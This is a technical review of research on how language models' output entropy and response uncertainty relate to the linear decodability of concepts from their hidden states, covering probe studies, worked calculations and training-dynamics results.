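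The result persists under moderate changes to the method. For Llama 8B, it was fairly stable at temperatures from 0.1 to 1, and four wordings of the death-year question gave correlations between −0.78 and −0.98. Wang and colleagues note exceptions at very high or low temperatures, with very small windows and with complex prompts. The exception at very low temperatures is unsurprising, because the answers then hardly vary even when the underlying probabilities are spread out.

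### Why the two should go together

The log-posterior theory described earlier gives a reason to expect this result. Suppose that a model's hidden state encodes a probability for each possible death year, that these probabilities are correct given what the model knows, and that the model answers by sampling from them. The best single guess a probe could make is then the average of the distribution, and its expected squared error is the variance of the distribution. The variance of the sampled answers estimates the same number. For any window of items, this gives

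highest possible R² = 1 − (average variance of the answers) / (variance of the true labels)

Suppose the true death years in a window have a standard deviation of 300 years. If the answers for each person have a standard deviation of 50 years, no probe can exceed an R² of 1 − 2,500/90,000, or about 0.97. If they have a standard deviation of 200 years, the limit is about 0.56. In a model that met these conditions, the best achievable R² would have to fall as response uncertainty rose, as long as the spread of the true labels didn't change much from window to window.

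Real models don't meet the conditions exactly. Instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident, so their answers vary less than they should. But the order of the items could still be roughly right, and Wang and colleagues' rank correlations depend only on order.

### Do uncertain answers draw on more features?

Wang and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how many coordinates of the hidden state matter. They used AttnLRP, which traces an answer back through the network and scores how much each coordinate contributed to it. They then set the least important coordinates to zero and tested the probe. On the Figures dataset with Llama 8B, a probe trained on the full hidden states kept about the same R² when only the top 30% of coordinates remained. A probe retrained on the masked states did well with the top 20%. They conclude that the model's answer and the probe rely on similar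 features.

Next they compared 5,000 items with low response uncertainty to 5,000 with high uncertainty. To reach its usual score, the probe needed about the top 20% of coordinates on the low-uncertainty items and about the top 40% on the high-uncertainty ones. On the Artworks dataset, with rank correlation as the score, it needed the top 5% and 30%, respectively.

Their argument is that when a model gives several answers to one question, each answer depends on different coordinates, so more coordinates matter in total. They then cite a bound from the theory of sparse regression. With high probability, the gap between a probe's error on new data and its error on training data is at most

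C σ² √(s log d / n)

where s is the number of coordinates that matter, d is the total number, n is the number of training examples, σ² is the noise and C is a constant. Raising s from 20% to 40% of the coordinates raises this limit by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

The bound only weakly supports the explanation. It applies to the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, while the probes here use ridge regression, which only shrinks them. Rotating the hidden space does not change how well ridge regression performs, but it can spread a signal from a few coordinates over all of them. The number of important coordinates, s, therefore cannot by itself determine how well a ridge probe works. The bound also grows with the noise variance, σ². If the model has only a rough idea of when an obscure person died, the relation between hidden state and true date is noisier, so the bound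 predicts a worse probe even if s stays the same.

The masking results are easier to accept as a description, since more coordinates do seem to matter for uncertain items. Keeping 20% of Llama 8B's 4,096 coordinates still leaves 819 numbers per name, so a comparison with randomly chosen coordinates would show how much the importance scores contribute. *SCIURus* (2025) provides separate evidence for the broader claim that answers and uncertainty have a common source. It disabled or restored parts of eight models on five datasets, mostly of factual questions, and found that a model's uncertainty arises in the same parts of the network that determine whether its answers are factual. This is consistent with shared features, but the study didn't test whether uncertain answers use more of them.

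### Fame and ambiguity

The simplest explanation may be that training data contains more text about famous things. A model trained on thousands of pages about George Washington should both give his death year consistently and represent it accurately.

Evidence suggests that frequency in the training data improves representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred together in the training data of OLMo and GPT-J models. The average count for a type of fact correlated strongly with whether the model formed a linear map from one half to the other. Once the count passed a threshold, a good map was very likely even early in training. Gurnee and Tegmark also found that their probes did worst on the New York City dataset, which they attribute to the obscurity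 of most of its entries. For Llama 2 70B, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.36 on the New York City dataset and 0.91 on the world dataset.

Fame also affects answers, but less uniformly. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity on Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4's recall of facts rose from 0.24 in the least popular of three groups to 0.39 in the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed below 0.09 in all three. Confidence may not vary with fame at all when the famous name is one of the possible answers. In multiple-choice tests, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found average confidence of about 0.54 to 0.59 at every level of popularity, while accuracy fell from 0.45 at the lowest level to 0.03 at the highest.

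Fame is compatible with the variance argument above, because it would explain why a model is less uncertain about some people than about others. But if fame drives both response uncertainty and the probe's score, making a model answer more consistently, for instance by lowering the temperature, gives no reason to expect better hidden states. A good test would check whether response uncertainty still predicts the probe's score among items of similar fame. Gurnee and Tegmark removed many obscure places and artworks by requiring at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years, but the remaining items still vary widely in fame.

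Ambiguity could also make both answers more uncertain and concepts harder to decode. *Prompting the Unknown* (2026) lists four sources of response uncertainty: an underspecified prompt, the quality of the model, variability in the task itself, and different wordings of the same meaning. Of these, only the quality of the model concerns what the model knows. For example, many towns have a "City Hall", so even a model that knew where each one was could give varied coordinates for the name, and a probe could fail on it. However, when Gurnee and Tegmark added a hint that a place was in the United States or New York, the probe's score barely changed. Ambiguity about the country or city is therefore unlikely to explain much of the probe's error, although ambiguity within New York could still matter.

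### Does sorting change the range of the labels?

R² compares a probe's error with the spread of the true labels, so sorting could change R² even if the model represents dates just as accurately. A probe with a typical error of 50 years has an R² of about 0.97 if the labels' standard deviation is 300 years, but only 0.75 if it is 100 years.

In the Figures dataset, this effect probably works against the reported result. The death years run from 1000 BC to AD 2000. Answers about ancient people can differ by centuries, while answers about people who died in the twentieth century are more likely to differ by a few years. Sorting by variance should therefore put many ancient people, with widely spread dates, in the uncertain windows. This would raise R² there, but Wang and colleagues found that it was lower. The headlines all date from 2010 to 2020, so their range can't change as much. For the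 three sets of places, the direction of the effect is hard to determine without knowing where the uncertain places are.

Wang and colleagues also scored the probes by rank correlation between predicted and true labels, and the link with response uncertainty remained, at −0.66 or stronger in every combination. A few huge errors therefore can't explain the link, but the range of dates could still affect it, because items with similar dates are harder to put in order. Reporting the error in years would help. So would training one probe on all the items and testing it window by window, because the separate probes differ in the quality of the hidden states and the examples they learned from.

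In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) present a way to study range on its own. They divide a news archive covering May 2020 to October 2025 into shorter and shorter periods, define a direction from early to late within each, and check how well positions along that direction order the days. They use finished embeddings instead of hidden states and don't measure response uncertainty, but the same division into periods would work on Wang and colleagues' data.

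### From the spread of answers to next-token entropy

The variance of sampled years is a poor substitute for entropy, because it depends on how far apart the answers are:

| Sampled answers, each equally likely | Variance | Entropy over answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1796, 1799 | 2.25 | 1 bit |
| 299, 1799 | 562,500 | 1 bit |
| Every year from 1790 to 1799 | 8.25 | 3.32 bits |

The second set has by far the highest variance, while the third has the highest entropy.

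For the three datasets of dates, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis using the entropy of the sampled answers instead of their variance. The rank correlations between response uncertainty and R² were again strong, between −0.71 and −0.99. The relationship was also much closer to linear, with Pearson correlations between −0.89 and −0.99, compared with −0.07 to −0.73 for variance. A few answers that are wrong by centuries can dominate an average variance but have little effect on an average entropy.

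The entropy of the answers is closer to output entropy, but the two still differ. If a model replies with only a year, the entropy of the whole answer equals the sum of the expected next-token entropies over that year's tokens. The entropy measured across twenty samples can be at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. Token entropy also includes uncertainty about wording, which disappears once the researchers extract the year. Wang and colleagues therefore measured something closest to between-class entropy, with each possible year as a class. The probe decodes the same classes, so this part of the entropy is the most likely to track its score.

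In ordinary text, most output entropy has little to do with gaps in a model's knowledge. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimated reducible loss, the part of a model's loss that better knowledge could remove, for the largest models in four families. On held-out text, the next-token entropy of a single model explained 10% to 27% of the variation in reducible loss, while disagreement among several models explained 27% to 54%. A linear probe on the hidden states did worse than entropy in all four families, and in three of them it did worse than always guessing the average. A simple probe may therefore estimate reducible loss poorly even from hidden states that make dates easy to decode.

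The link also depends on whether the model answers the question at all. Wang and colleagues found a strong correspondence only in instruction-tuned models. In base models, a probe could fit well even when the responses were disorganised and inaccurate. All of Gurnee and Tegmark's Llama 2 probes, including the one that reached an R² of 0.91 for the world's places, used base models. High response uncertainty in a base model may only mean that it continues the text in many ways, because it hasn't been trained to reply with a year.

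### Average entropy and accuracy on tasks

If output entropy in general reflected how well a model represents what it needs for a task, one might expect it to rise on tasks the model does badly. Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, found almost no such rise. The study gave gpt-4o-mini 1,000 mathematics problems at each of three levels of difficulty:

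| Problems | Accuracy | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95.0% | 0.172 nats |
| MATH, level 3 | 81.9% | 0.167 nats |
| MATH, level 5 | 61.8% | 0.186 nats |

Accuracy varied by 33 percentage points, but mean entropy varied by only 0.019 nats. In a smaller test with 18 physics questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100%, 67% and 17% on three types of question, with mean entropies of 0.091, 0.103 and 0.102 nats respectively.

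Averaging entropy over the whole response could hide a real effect. Suppose a solution has 300 tokens and the model splits its probability evenly between two values at one decisive step. That step adds one bit of entropy but raises the average by only 0.003 bits. Gamal Eldin acknowledges this dilution and limits the claim to averages over types of problem. Entropy could still separate right from wrong answers within each type, and earlier work finds that entropy predicts correctness better than chance, especially at the tokens of the final answer. The calculation also ignored all but the ten most probable tokens at each step.

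The test for equal entropy is also lenient. Gamal Eldin counts differences of up to 0.10 nats as negligible, but for Llama 70B the entropies themselves are about that large, so the test would barely detect a fall to zero in the entropy of one type of question. The result for gpt-4o-mini doesn't depend on this margin, and is good evidence that, for that model, mean entropy over a response indicates little about how difficult a mathematics problem is.

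Prompt entropy is no more informative. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy over the tokens of each question, then sampled 64 answers to it. The rank correlation between prompt entropy and the share of correct answers averaged 0.07 over three sets of competition problems. Such a weak correlation is plausible because prompt entropy measures how predictable a question's wording is, and a hard problem can have ordinary wording.

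Jin and colleagues also tracked entropy and benchmark scores during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The sign of the correlation between the two depended on the task. It was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.63 on an instruction-following test, and between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks. These results suggest limits on how well entropy can predict performance, but they don't directly measure how entropy relates to decodability, because neither Jin and colleagues nor Gamal Eldin trained a probe for a concept.

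### Decodable tasks and correct answers

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) compared task decodability with accuracy. They gave models a few worked examples of an unnamed task, such as finding the first noun in a sentence or combining two binary numbers with AND. To measure decodability, they took the hidden state just before the answer and found its ten nearest neighbours among states from all the tasks. They counted the classification as correct if most of those neighbours came from the same task. Task decodability is the share of correct classifications at the layer that encodes the tasks best.

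Models generally did better on tasks that were easier to decode. This held for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models of several sizes and for Mamba 8B, which is not a transformer. Decodability and accuracy also rose together during the training of OLMo 7B. To test causality, Han and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its average over examples in which the model inferred the task correctly. Accuracy rose by up to 14% on tasks with clearly separate hidden states, but only about 2% on tasks whose states overlapped.

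Decodability was not enough for good answers, however. Han and colleagues tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B with better prompting and by training either its first or its last ten layers:

| | Decodability, parts of speech | Accuracy, parts of speech | Decodability, binary operations | Accuracy, binary operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Better prompting | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |
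| Training the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Training the last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |

With better prompting, the part-of-speech tasks became almost perfectly decodable, but the model still got about two-thirds of the answers wrong. Training the last ten layers more than doubled accuracy on binary operations without changing decodability, because the researchers measured decodability at an earlier layer. A model has to identify the task and then carry it out, and decodability measures only the first step. For the death-year questions, the concept the probe reads is already the answer, which may be why response uncertainty and probe scores correlate so closely there.

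### The entropy of a probe

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report lower entropy for larger models, but they measured the entropy of a probe's predictions rather than the model's output. The result therefore does not show that larger models combine lower output entropy with better representations. They tested 27 contrasts between words, such as male and female or English and French, in three Pythia models. For each contrast, they trained a logistic regression probe on the words' hidden states to tell the two sides apart. The entropy of the probe's predicted probabilities was typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits for the model with 70 million parameters and mostly below 0.15 bits for those with 1.4 and 2.8 billion.

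A probe's entropy is separate from the model's output entropy. Given only the word "king", a probe could be certain that the word refers to a male while the model's output probability is spread over thousands of possible next words.

Low probe entropy is also an imperfect measure of decodability. A probe that gives one side a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits whether it is right or wrong. Larger models also have longer hidden states, with 512 numbers per token in the smallest of the three and 2,560 in the largest. With more numbers and the same limited list of words, a probe can separate its training examples more easily and may become more confident for that reason alone. Accuracy on held-out words, with a control task to check for memorisation, would be better evidence that the larger models represent these contrasts more clearly. Measuring next-token entropy on the same words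 would show whether it changes with probe accuracy.

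## Why can entropy rise while concept decoding improves?

Recognising a concept can make a model less certain about the next token. After a false statement, for example, the next statement may be harder to predict. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers became less certain about what followed false statements at the same time as probes became able to separate true statements from false ones. There is much less evidence from large pretrained models, and other causes could produce a similar pattern.

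### Three possible explanations

Entropy may rise because the model learns that more continuations are possible. Suppose a small model has memorised "dog" as the next word after "The vet treated the". Training on texts in which cats, horses and rabbits appear in the same place raises the entropy of its next-word prediction. The same training may also make the context's hidden state more like those of other contexts that precede animals, so that a probe can more easily detect that an animal comes next.

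*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a reason to expect that entropy can rise while concept decoding improves. It represents the training data as a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each context, where an entry is 1 if the token follows the context somewhere in the data. After centring, the main directions of this matrix are the concepts that emerge during training. A concept can therefore emerge from contexts that share many possible next tokens.

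Alternatively, the classes may separate more clearly inside the network while the training targets keep the output broad. Label smoothing has this effect. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class. With ten classes, label smoothing might set a target of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A classifier that meets this target exactly has an entropy of 0.72 bits, even if it never confuses two classes. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) finds that label smoothing produces more compact clusters than ordinary training, but it also spaces the clusters evenly, which removes information about which classes are similar. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) applies label smoothing to language models to raise entropy and counter overconfidence.

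Training may also have corrected the model's overconfidence. Shrinking all the logits would raise entropy but, as explained earlier, leave every probe score unchanged, so a loss of overconfidence can't by itself explain better decoding. Higher entropy also isn't always a correction. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Arabic spread out its probabilities without moving them towards the correct answers, and accuracy hardly improved.

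### A worked example

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to a wrong answer, 0.35 to the right answer and 0.05 to one other answer. After more training, it assigns 0.40 to the right answer and 0.30 to each of the others. The table also shows what happens if the original model's temperature doubles instead:

| | Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
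| Original model | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.19 bits | 1.51 bits |
| Original model at double temperature | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1.43 bits | 1.43 bits |
| After more training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.57 bits | 1.32 bits |

Entropy rises and loss falls with both the extra training and the higher temperature, but only the extra training makes the right answer the most probable, because changing the temperature cannot reorder the answers. Higher entropy and lower loss together are therefore not enough to show that the model has learned to tell the answers apart.

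Whether uncertainty about a concept rises or falls in the example depends on how the answers are grouped into classes. If the right answer and the second wrong answer are both animals and the first wrong answer is a tool, the probability of an animal rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The between-class entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the overall increase comes entirely from uncertainty about which animal. If the right answer is the only animal, the probability of an animal rises from 0.35 to 0.40 and the between-class entropy rises slightly, from 0.93 to 0.97 bits.

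### Which measurements would separate the explanations?

The explanations can be true together, but each makes different predictions:

| Measurement | More continuations are possible | Classes separate only inside the network | The model was overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen text | Falls | Need not fall | Falls |
| Where entropy rises | Mostly within classes | Anywhere | Where entropy was below loss |
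| Rescaling the old logits | Does not reproduce the new output | Does not improve the probe | Reproduces most of the new output |
| Probe score | Rises along with better class predictions | Rises without them | Does not change for this reason |

Researchers can test whether information about a concept reaches the output by training one decoder on the last hidden state and another on the logits. The logits are a function of the hidden state, so they can't contain information that it lacks. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) ran this test on Pythia-1.4B in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Every prompt contained a list of six entities, each with a task, followed by some distracting text and a question asking what one entity's task was.

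The logits may contain the right answer even when the model's top choice is wrong. Suppose the correct class is either 0 or 1, the first logit is always 0, and the second is the class number minus 2. The model always chooses class 0 because the second logit is either −2 or −1, both below the first. But the second logit still identifies the correct class exactly. Therefore, a probe that is more accurate than the model's top choice does not prove that the information is missing from the output.

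Ravulapalli and Chadha found no advantage for the decoder with access to the hidden state on questions that the fully trained model answered wrongly. The difference in log loss was −0.007 (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162), but each decoder had only 20 training examples per task, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. The logits also came closer to favoring the right answer during training. Among the model's errors, the right answer ranked second in 12 of 232 cases after 1,000 steps and in 43 of 193 at the end, and the median gap between its logit and the winning one fell from 2.94 to 1.63. They did not report output entropy, but one could calculate the part that concerns the candidate answers from the same logits.

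Comparisons between probes and model outputs need a control for false positives. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tested probes on labels for which the hidden states held no information beyond what was in the outputs. In some comparisons, the probe still appeared to have an advantage.

It is harder to test whether extra uncertainty is justified, because nobody knows the true next-token probabilities for natural text, but a larger model's probabilities can approximate them. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) found a strong correlation between the entropies of small and large models. For example, models of any size are often uncertain after a full stop. If training raises a small model's entropy mainly where a larger model is also uncertain, the increase is more likely to be justified.

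### Why a model would learn to track truth

Ravfogel and colleagues start from the hypothesis that true statements tend to occur near true statements, and false ones near false ones. To test it, they used news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events with definite labels had not happened. Pairs of such events in the same article were about twice as common as expected by chance, at 0.090% of pairs instead of 0.044%. This is indirect evidence, since an accurate article can report that something did not happen.

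Their artificial data makes the dependence much stronger. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, which stand for a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. For example, the tokens could represent "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". A hidden truth bit applies to the whole sequence. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, meaning only that each is the one that usually follows its subject. Otherwise, the data generator draws both at random from the set of all attributes, A.

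Before predicting y′, a model can check whether y was the correct attribute for x. Suppose it ignores this clue. The best it can do is give the correct second attribute a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ) / |A|

and each wrong one (1 − ρ) / |A|, where |A| is the number of attributes. If |A| is large, the average loss is approximately

H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ |A|

where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) is the entropy of the truth bit. The first term is the cost of not knowing whether the sequence is true. The second is the cost of guessing a random attribute when it is false.

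A model that infers the truth bit from the first pair removes the first term of its loss, H₂(ρ) bits per sequence, but not the second. The reduction is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Training requires no truth labels, because tracking truth reduces the ordinary prediction loss.

### What normalisation contributes

The simplest model in the paper has one attention layer, which gives equal weight to every token so far. Each token has its own coordinates, so the researchers could see what the layer had learned. Training produced a matrix W that transforms the tokens' vectors before the layer averages them. Apart from terms that depend only on position, it acts as follows:

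W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

Here e is a token's input vector, u is the direction that raises a token's logit, g(x) is the correct attribute for x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject y belongs to. The coefficients α and β are positive.

For example, "France" contributes a negative France vector and raises the logit for "Paris", while "Paris" contributes a positive France vector and lowers that logit. These contributions cancel if the coefficients are equal. The contributions of "France" and "Rome" don't cancel, because "Rome" contributes a positive Italy vector and lowers the logit for "Rome". The squared length of the summed contributions is greater for a false pair than for a true one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

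The normalisation step then divides the vector by its length. The vector is shorter after a true pair than after a false one, so the division leaves larger logits and a sharper prediction of the second attribute. Normalisation therefore works like a temperature that depends on whether the pair is true. After a false pair, the uncancelled contribution to the logit for "Paris" also ties with the logit for the correct second attribute.

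The same step makes truth linearly decodable. Before that step, the hidden states for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. A linear probe's scores for the two true pairs must therefore have the same sum as its scores for the two false pairs, so the probe can't score both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

To see how normalisation changes this, suppose all four coefficients are 1 and the position terms cancel. The hidden state at y includes the token's own vector and a vector that marks its position, each of length 1. The state's length is √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false one. Normalisation divides the state by its length, which shrinks the position component to 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. A probe can therefore tell true pairs from false ones with a threshold between those values. In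 this model, the same computation makes truth decodable and raises entropy after false statements.

### Memorisation first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained all the parameters, including the attention and embeddings, of a one-layer model with a hidden size of 256. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the sequences were true. They trained and tested their probes on equal numbers of true and false sequences.

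Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model memorised the facts. It predicted more than 99% of the attributes correctly in true sequences, but it also gave the memorised attribute a probability near 1 in false ones. Truth became linearly decodable quite suddenly, after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the probability of the memorised attribute fell in false sequences. All attributes are equally likely there, so the best prediction spreads probability evenly across them.

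The delay is plausible because the truth bit so rarely matters. With ρ = 0.99, a batch of 128 contains only about one false sequence. The delay grew as ρ increased, but truth still became decodable at ρ = 0.999. At ρ = 1, where tracking truth had no benefit, the fully trained model did not learn to represent it.

The simplest model, whose attention was fixed, learned a truth direction even at ρ = 1. Its layer had to mix the first pair into the second prediction, and the cancellation was a by-product of learning the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found that when they also trained the attention, the model learned to ignore the first pair. The reduction in loss is therefore a good explanation for why the fully trained model tracks truth, but other designs may represent truth without that reduction.

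### From artificial data to pretrained models

The same sequence of events occurred with facts in ordinary language. Ravfogel and colleagues used CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements about relations such as where a person works. They made false statements by replacing the attribute with another of the same kind, then paired statements so that both were true or both were false. As before, 99% of the pairs were true. The transformers had a hidden size of 256 and two, five or nine layers, this time with feed-forward networks.

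The models quickly memorised the facts. Later, a linear encoding of truth emerged and entropy rose on false sequences. For the relation the paper shows in detail, a linear probe at the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly by the end of training. Confidence on false sequences took longer to fall in some runs than in others. These results are the most direct evidence that entropy and decoding accuracy can both rise in the same model, but each model learned only one relation, and the researchers built the dependence between statements into the data.

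Researchers tested whether false context affects Llama 3 8B's predictions and whether the truth direction contributes to the effect. The model completed statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer's probability was lower by a factor of 4.55 after two false statements than after two true ones. Linear classifiers separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and last layers. They would be unlikely to do so in an untrained network. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on a randomly initialised Llama 3.1 8B and 1.0 on the pretrained model.

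For the intervention, Ravfogel and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones, then added three times this difference at every position in layer 11. The correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false statements. This suggests that this truth direction affects the output, though a comparison with random directions of the same size would strengthen the evidence. The test measured the probability of the correct answer rather than entropy, so it doesn't show that the direction controls the model's overall uncertainty.

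They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. Each prompt contained four statements. The first three formed the context and were either all true or all false. The entropy gap below is the entropy of the final prediction after a false context minus the entropy after a true one. Memorisation is the share of final tokens that the model ranked first. The probe predicted whether the context was true.

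| Training step | Entropy gap | Memorisation | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.219 | 0.242 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 0.286 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 0.329 | 0.727 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 0.419 | 0.822 | 0.799 |
| 120,000 | 0.536 | 0.842 | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 0.565 | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 0.518 | 0.875 | 0.831 |

The gap grew as truth became easier to decode, which fits the hypothesis. But the gap could have grown without entropy rising after false context. Entropy may have fallen only after true context, or in both cases but more after true context. The latter is quite possible, since the model was also getting much better at predicting the final token. The table therefore doesn't establish that output entropy and decodability rose together in Pythia.

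The two phases were also less distinct than in the small models. Memorisation, the entropy gap and the probe's score all rose between steps 1,000 and 3,000. Small changes in the score may be noise, since the untrained model had an AUC of 0.383, compared with 0.5 for chance. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation made truth linearly decodable in this model. The signal emerged gradually across many layers, so its mechanism probably differs from the one in the one-layer model.

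### Why the answer depends on the test set

When a model learns to track truth, its average entropy can rise or fall, depending on how many false sequences the average includes. The next table gives calculated values for ideal predictors in the artificial set-up, with ρ = 0.99 and 512 attributes. They are not measurements from the paper.

| Prediction of the second attribute | True sequences | False sequences | Training mix, 1% false | Balanced test set, 50% false |
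|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ignoring truth | 0.17 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Entropy, using truth | Near 0 | 9 bits | 0.09 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Loss, ignoring truth | 0.01 bits | 15.6 bits | 0.17 bits | 7.8 bits |
| Loss, using truth | Near 0 | 9 bits | 0.09 bits | 4.5 bits |

A predictor that ignores truth gives the memorised attribute a probability of about 0.99 in every sequence and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the other 511 attributes, so its entropy is 0.17 bits. A predictor that uses truth has almost zero entropy after a true pair. After a false pair, it gives all 512 attributes equal probability, so its entropy is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. Its average entropy is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 bits on the training mix and 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 bits on the balanced test set.

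The same improvement therefore halves average entropy on one set and multiplies it by about 26 on the other. Average entropy rises when false sequences make up more than 0.17 / 9, or about 1.9%, of a test set. Researchers often balance their test sets to make probe accuracy easier to interpret, but for a rare concept this can reverse the apparent relationship between entropy and decodability.

The table also shows that a predictor can be overconfident on some inputs but not on average. A predictor that does not use truth has an entropy of 0.17 bits on both true and false sequences. Its loss is 15.6 bits on false sequences, where it is overconfident, and 0.01 bits on true sequences, where it is slightly underconfident. These errors cancel on the training mix, where entropy and loss are equal.

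Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that this equality holds for language models in general once training has converged. Multiply every logit z_j by a factor s. If y is the actual next token, the loss, measured in nats, is

log Σ_j exp(s z_j) − s z_y

At a minimum, a small change in s can't reduce the average loss, so its derivative at s = 1 must be zero:

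average of (Σ_j p_j z_j − z_y) = 0

The entropy at each position is log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_j p_j z_j, and the loss is log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y. They differ only in their second terms, which have equal averages by the previous equation, so average entropy on the training data equals average loss.

Zucchet and Linderman found a close match in the OLMo 2 and Pythia families, even though developers usually stop training before full convergence. After supervised fine-tuning of the OLMo 2 models, the match held on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data.

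This result limits two of the explanations. Among converged models, one with lower loss on its training data also has lower average entropy on that data. Better predictions can therefore raise entropy on some inputs or on a different test set, but not on average over the training mix. A converged model is also not overconfident on average over that mix, so any correction of overconfidence must apply to particular kinds of input, such as the false sequences here.

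If a model hasn't converged, its average entropy can rise even on the training mix when it learns to track truth. Suppose that, during the memorisation phase, it gives the memorised attribute a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.99. Its loss on the training mix is only 0.02 bits higher, but its entropy is 0.02 bits instead of 0.17. If it then learns to track truth, its average entropy on the training mix rises to 0.09 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues say only that the probability during the memorisation phase is around 1, which fits either value. A plot of average entropy and loss on the training mix would show whether the model became less overconfident overall.

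### Do other models show both increases?

There is little direct evidence that output entropy and decodability rise together, except in the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues studied. Several other studies find that entropy rises alongside some other improvement, or rises in some model families but not others. They don't measure how well a probe can decode a concept.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result from comparing the accuracy and mean entropy of four models. Between the weakest model, Qwen-0.6B, and the next, labelled DS-Qw-1B, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 54.7% and mean entropy rose from 0.415 to 0.442 nats. Accuracy kept rising across the remaining two models, but entropy fell, and the best model had 71.8% accuracy and a mean entropy of 0.171 nats. Because these are separate models, the comparison doesn't show how entropy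 changes as one model learns.

Model families also differ in how entropy changes while they write an answer. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. From the early to the late part of the answers, entropy rose from 0.51 to 1.00 in a Gemma model and from 0.25 to 0.50 in a Qwen model. It fell from 0.87 to 0.48 in a Llama model and from 0.53 to 0.002 in a DeepSeek model. Probes for truth at the same positions would show whether the representation of truth becomes clearer or less clear as entropy rises in the Gemma and Qwen models.

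Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) found in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* that, in mathematical reasoning, entropy tends to fall towards zero over a correct solution but stays flat and noisy over an incorrect one. But choosing the solution with the lowest entropy did not reliably improve accuracy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, choosing the lowest-entropy solution out of five raised accuracy from an average of 40% to 48% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but lowered it from 67% to 60% for Qwen3-8B.

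Entropy at an intermediate layer can also change in the opposite direction from output entropy. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuning Mistral 7B with explanations generally gave higher entropy in blocks 26 to 31 than fine-tuning without them, but entropy at the last block was lower. Measuring only the earlier blocks could therefore show an increase even though the final prediction had become more certain.

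King and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with an added penalty for curvature in the path of hidden states at layers 7 and 8. Straighter paths led to modestly lower token entropy without worse validation loss. They measured this effect only on sentences for which the penalty reduced curvature and an opposite penalty increased it, so it may be smaller on other text. They did not test whether the straighter hidden states also made concepts easier to decode.

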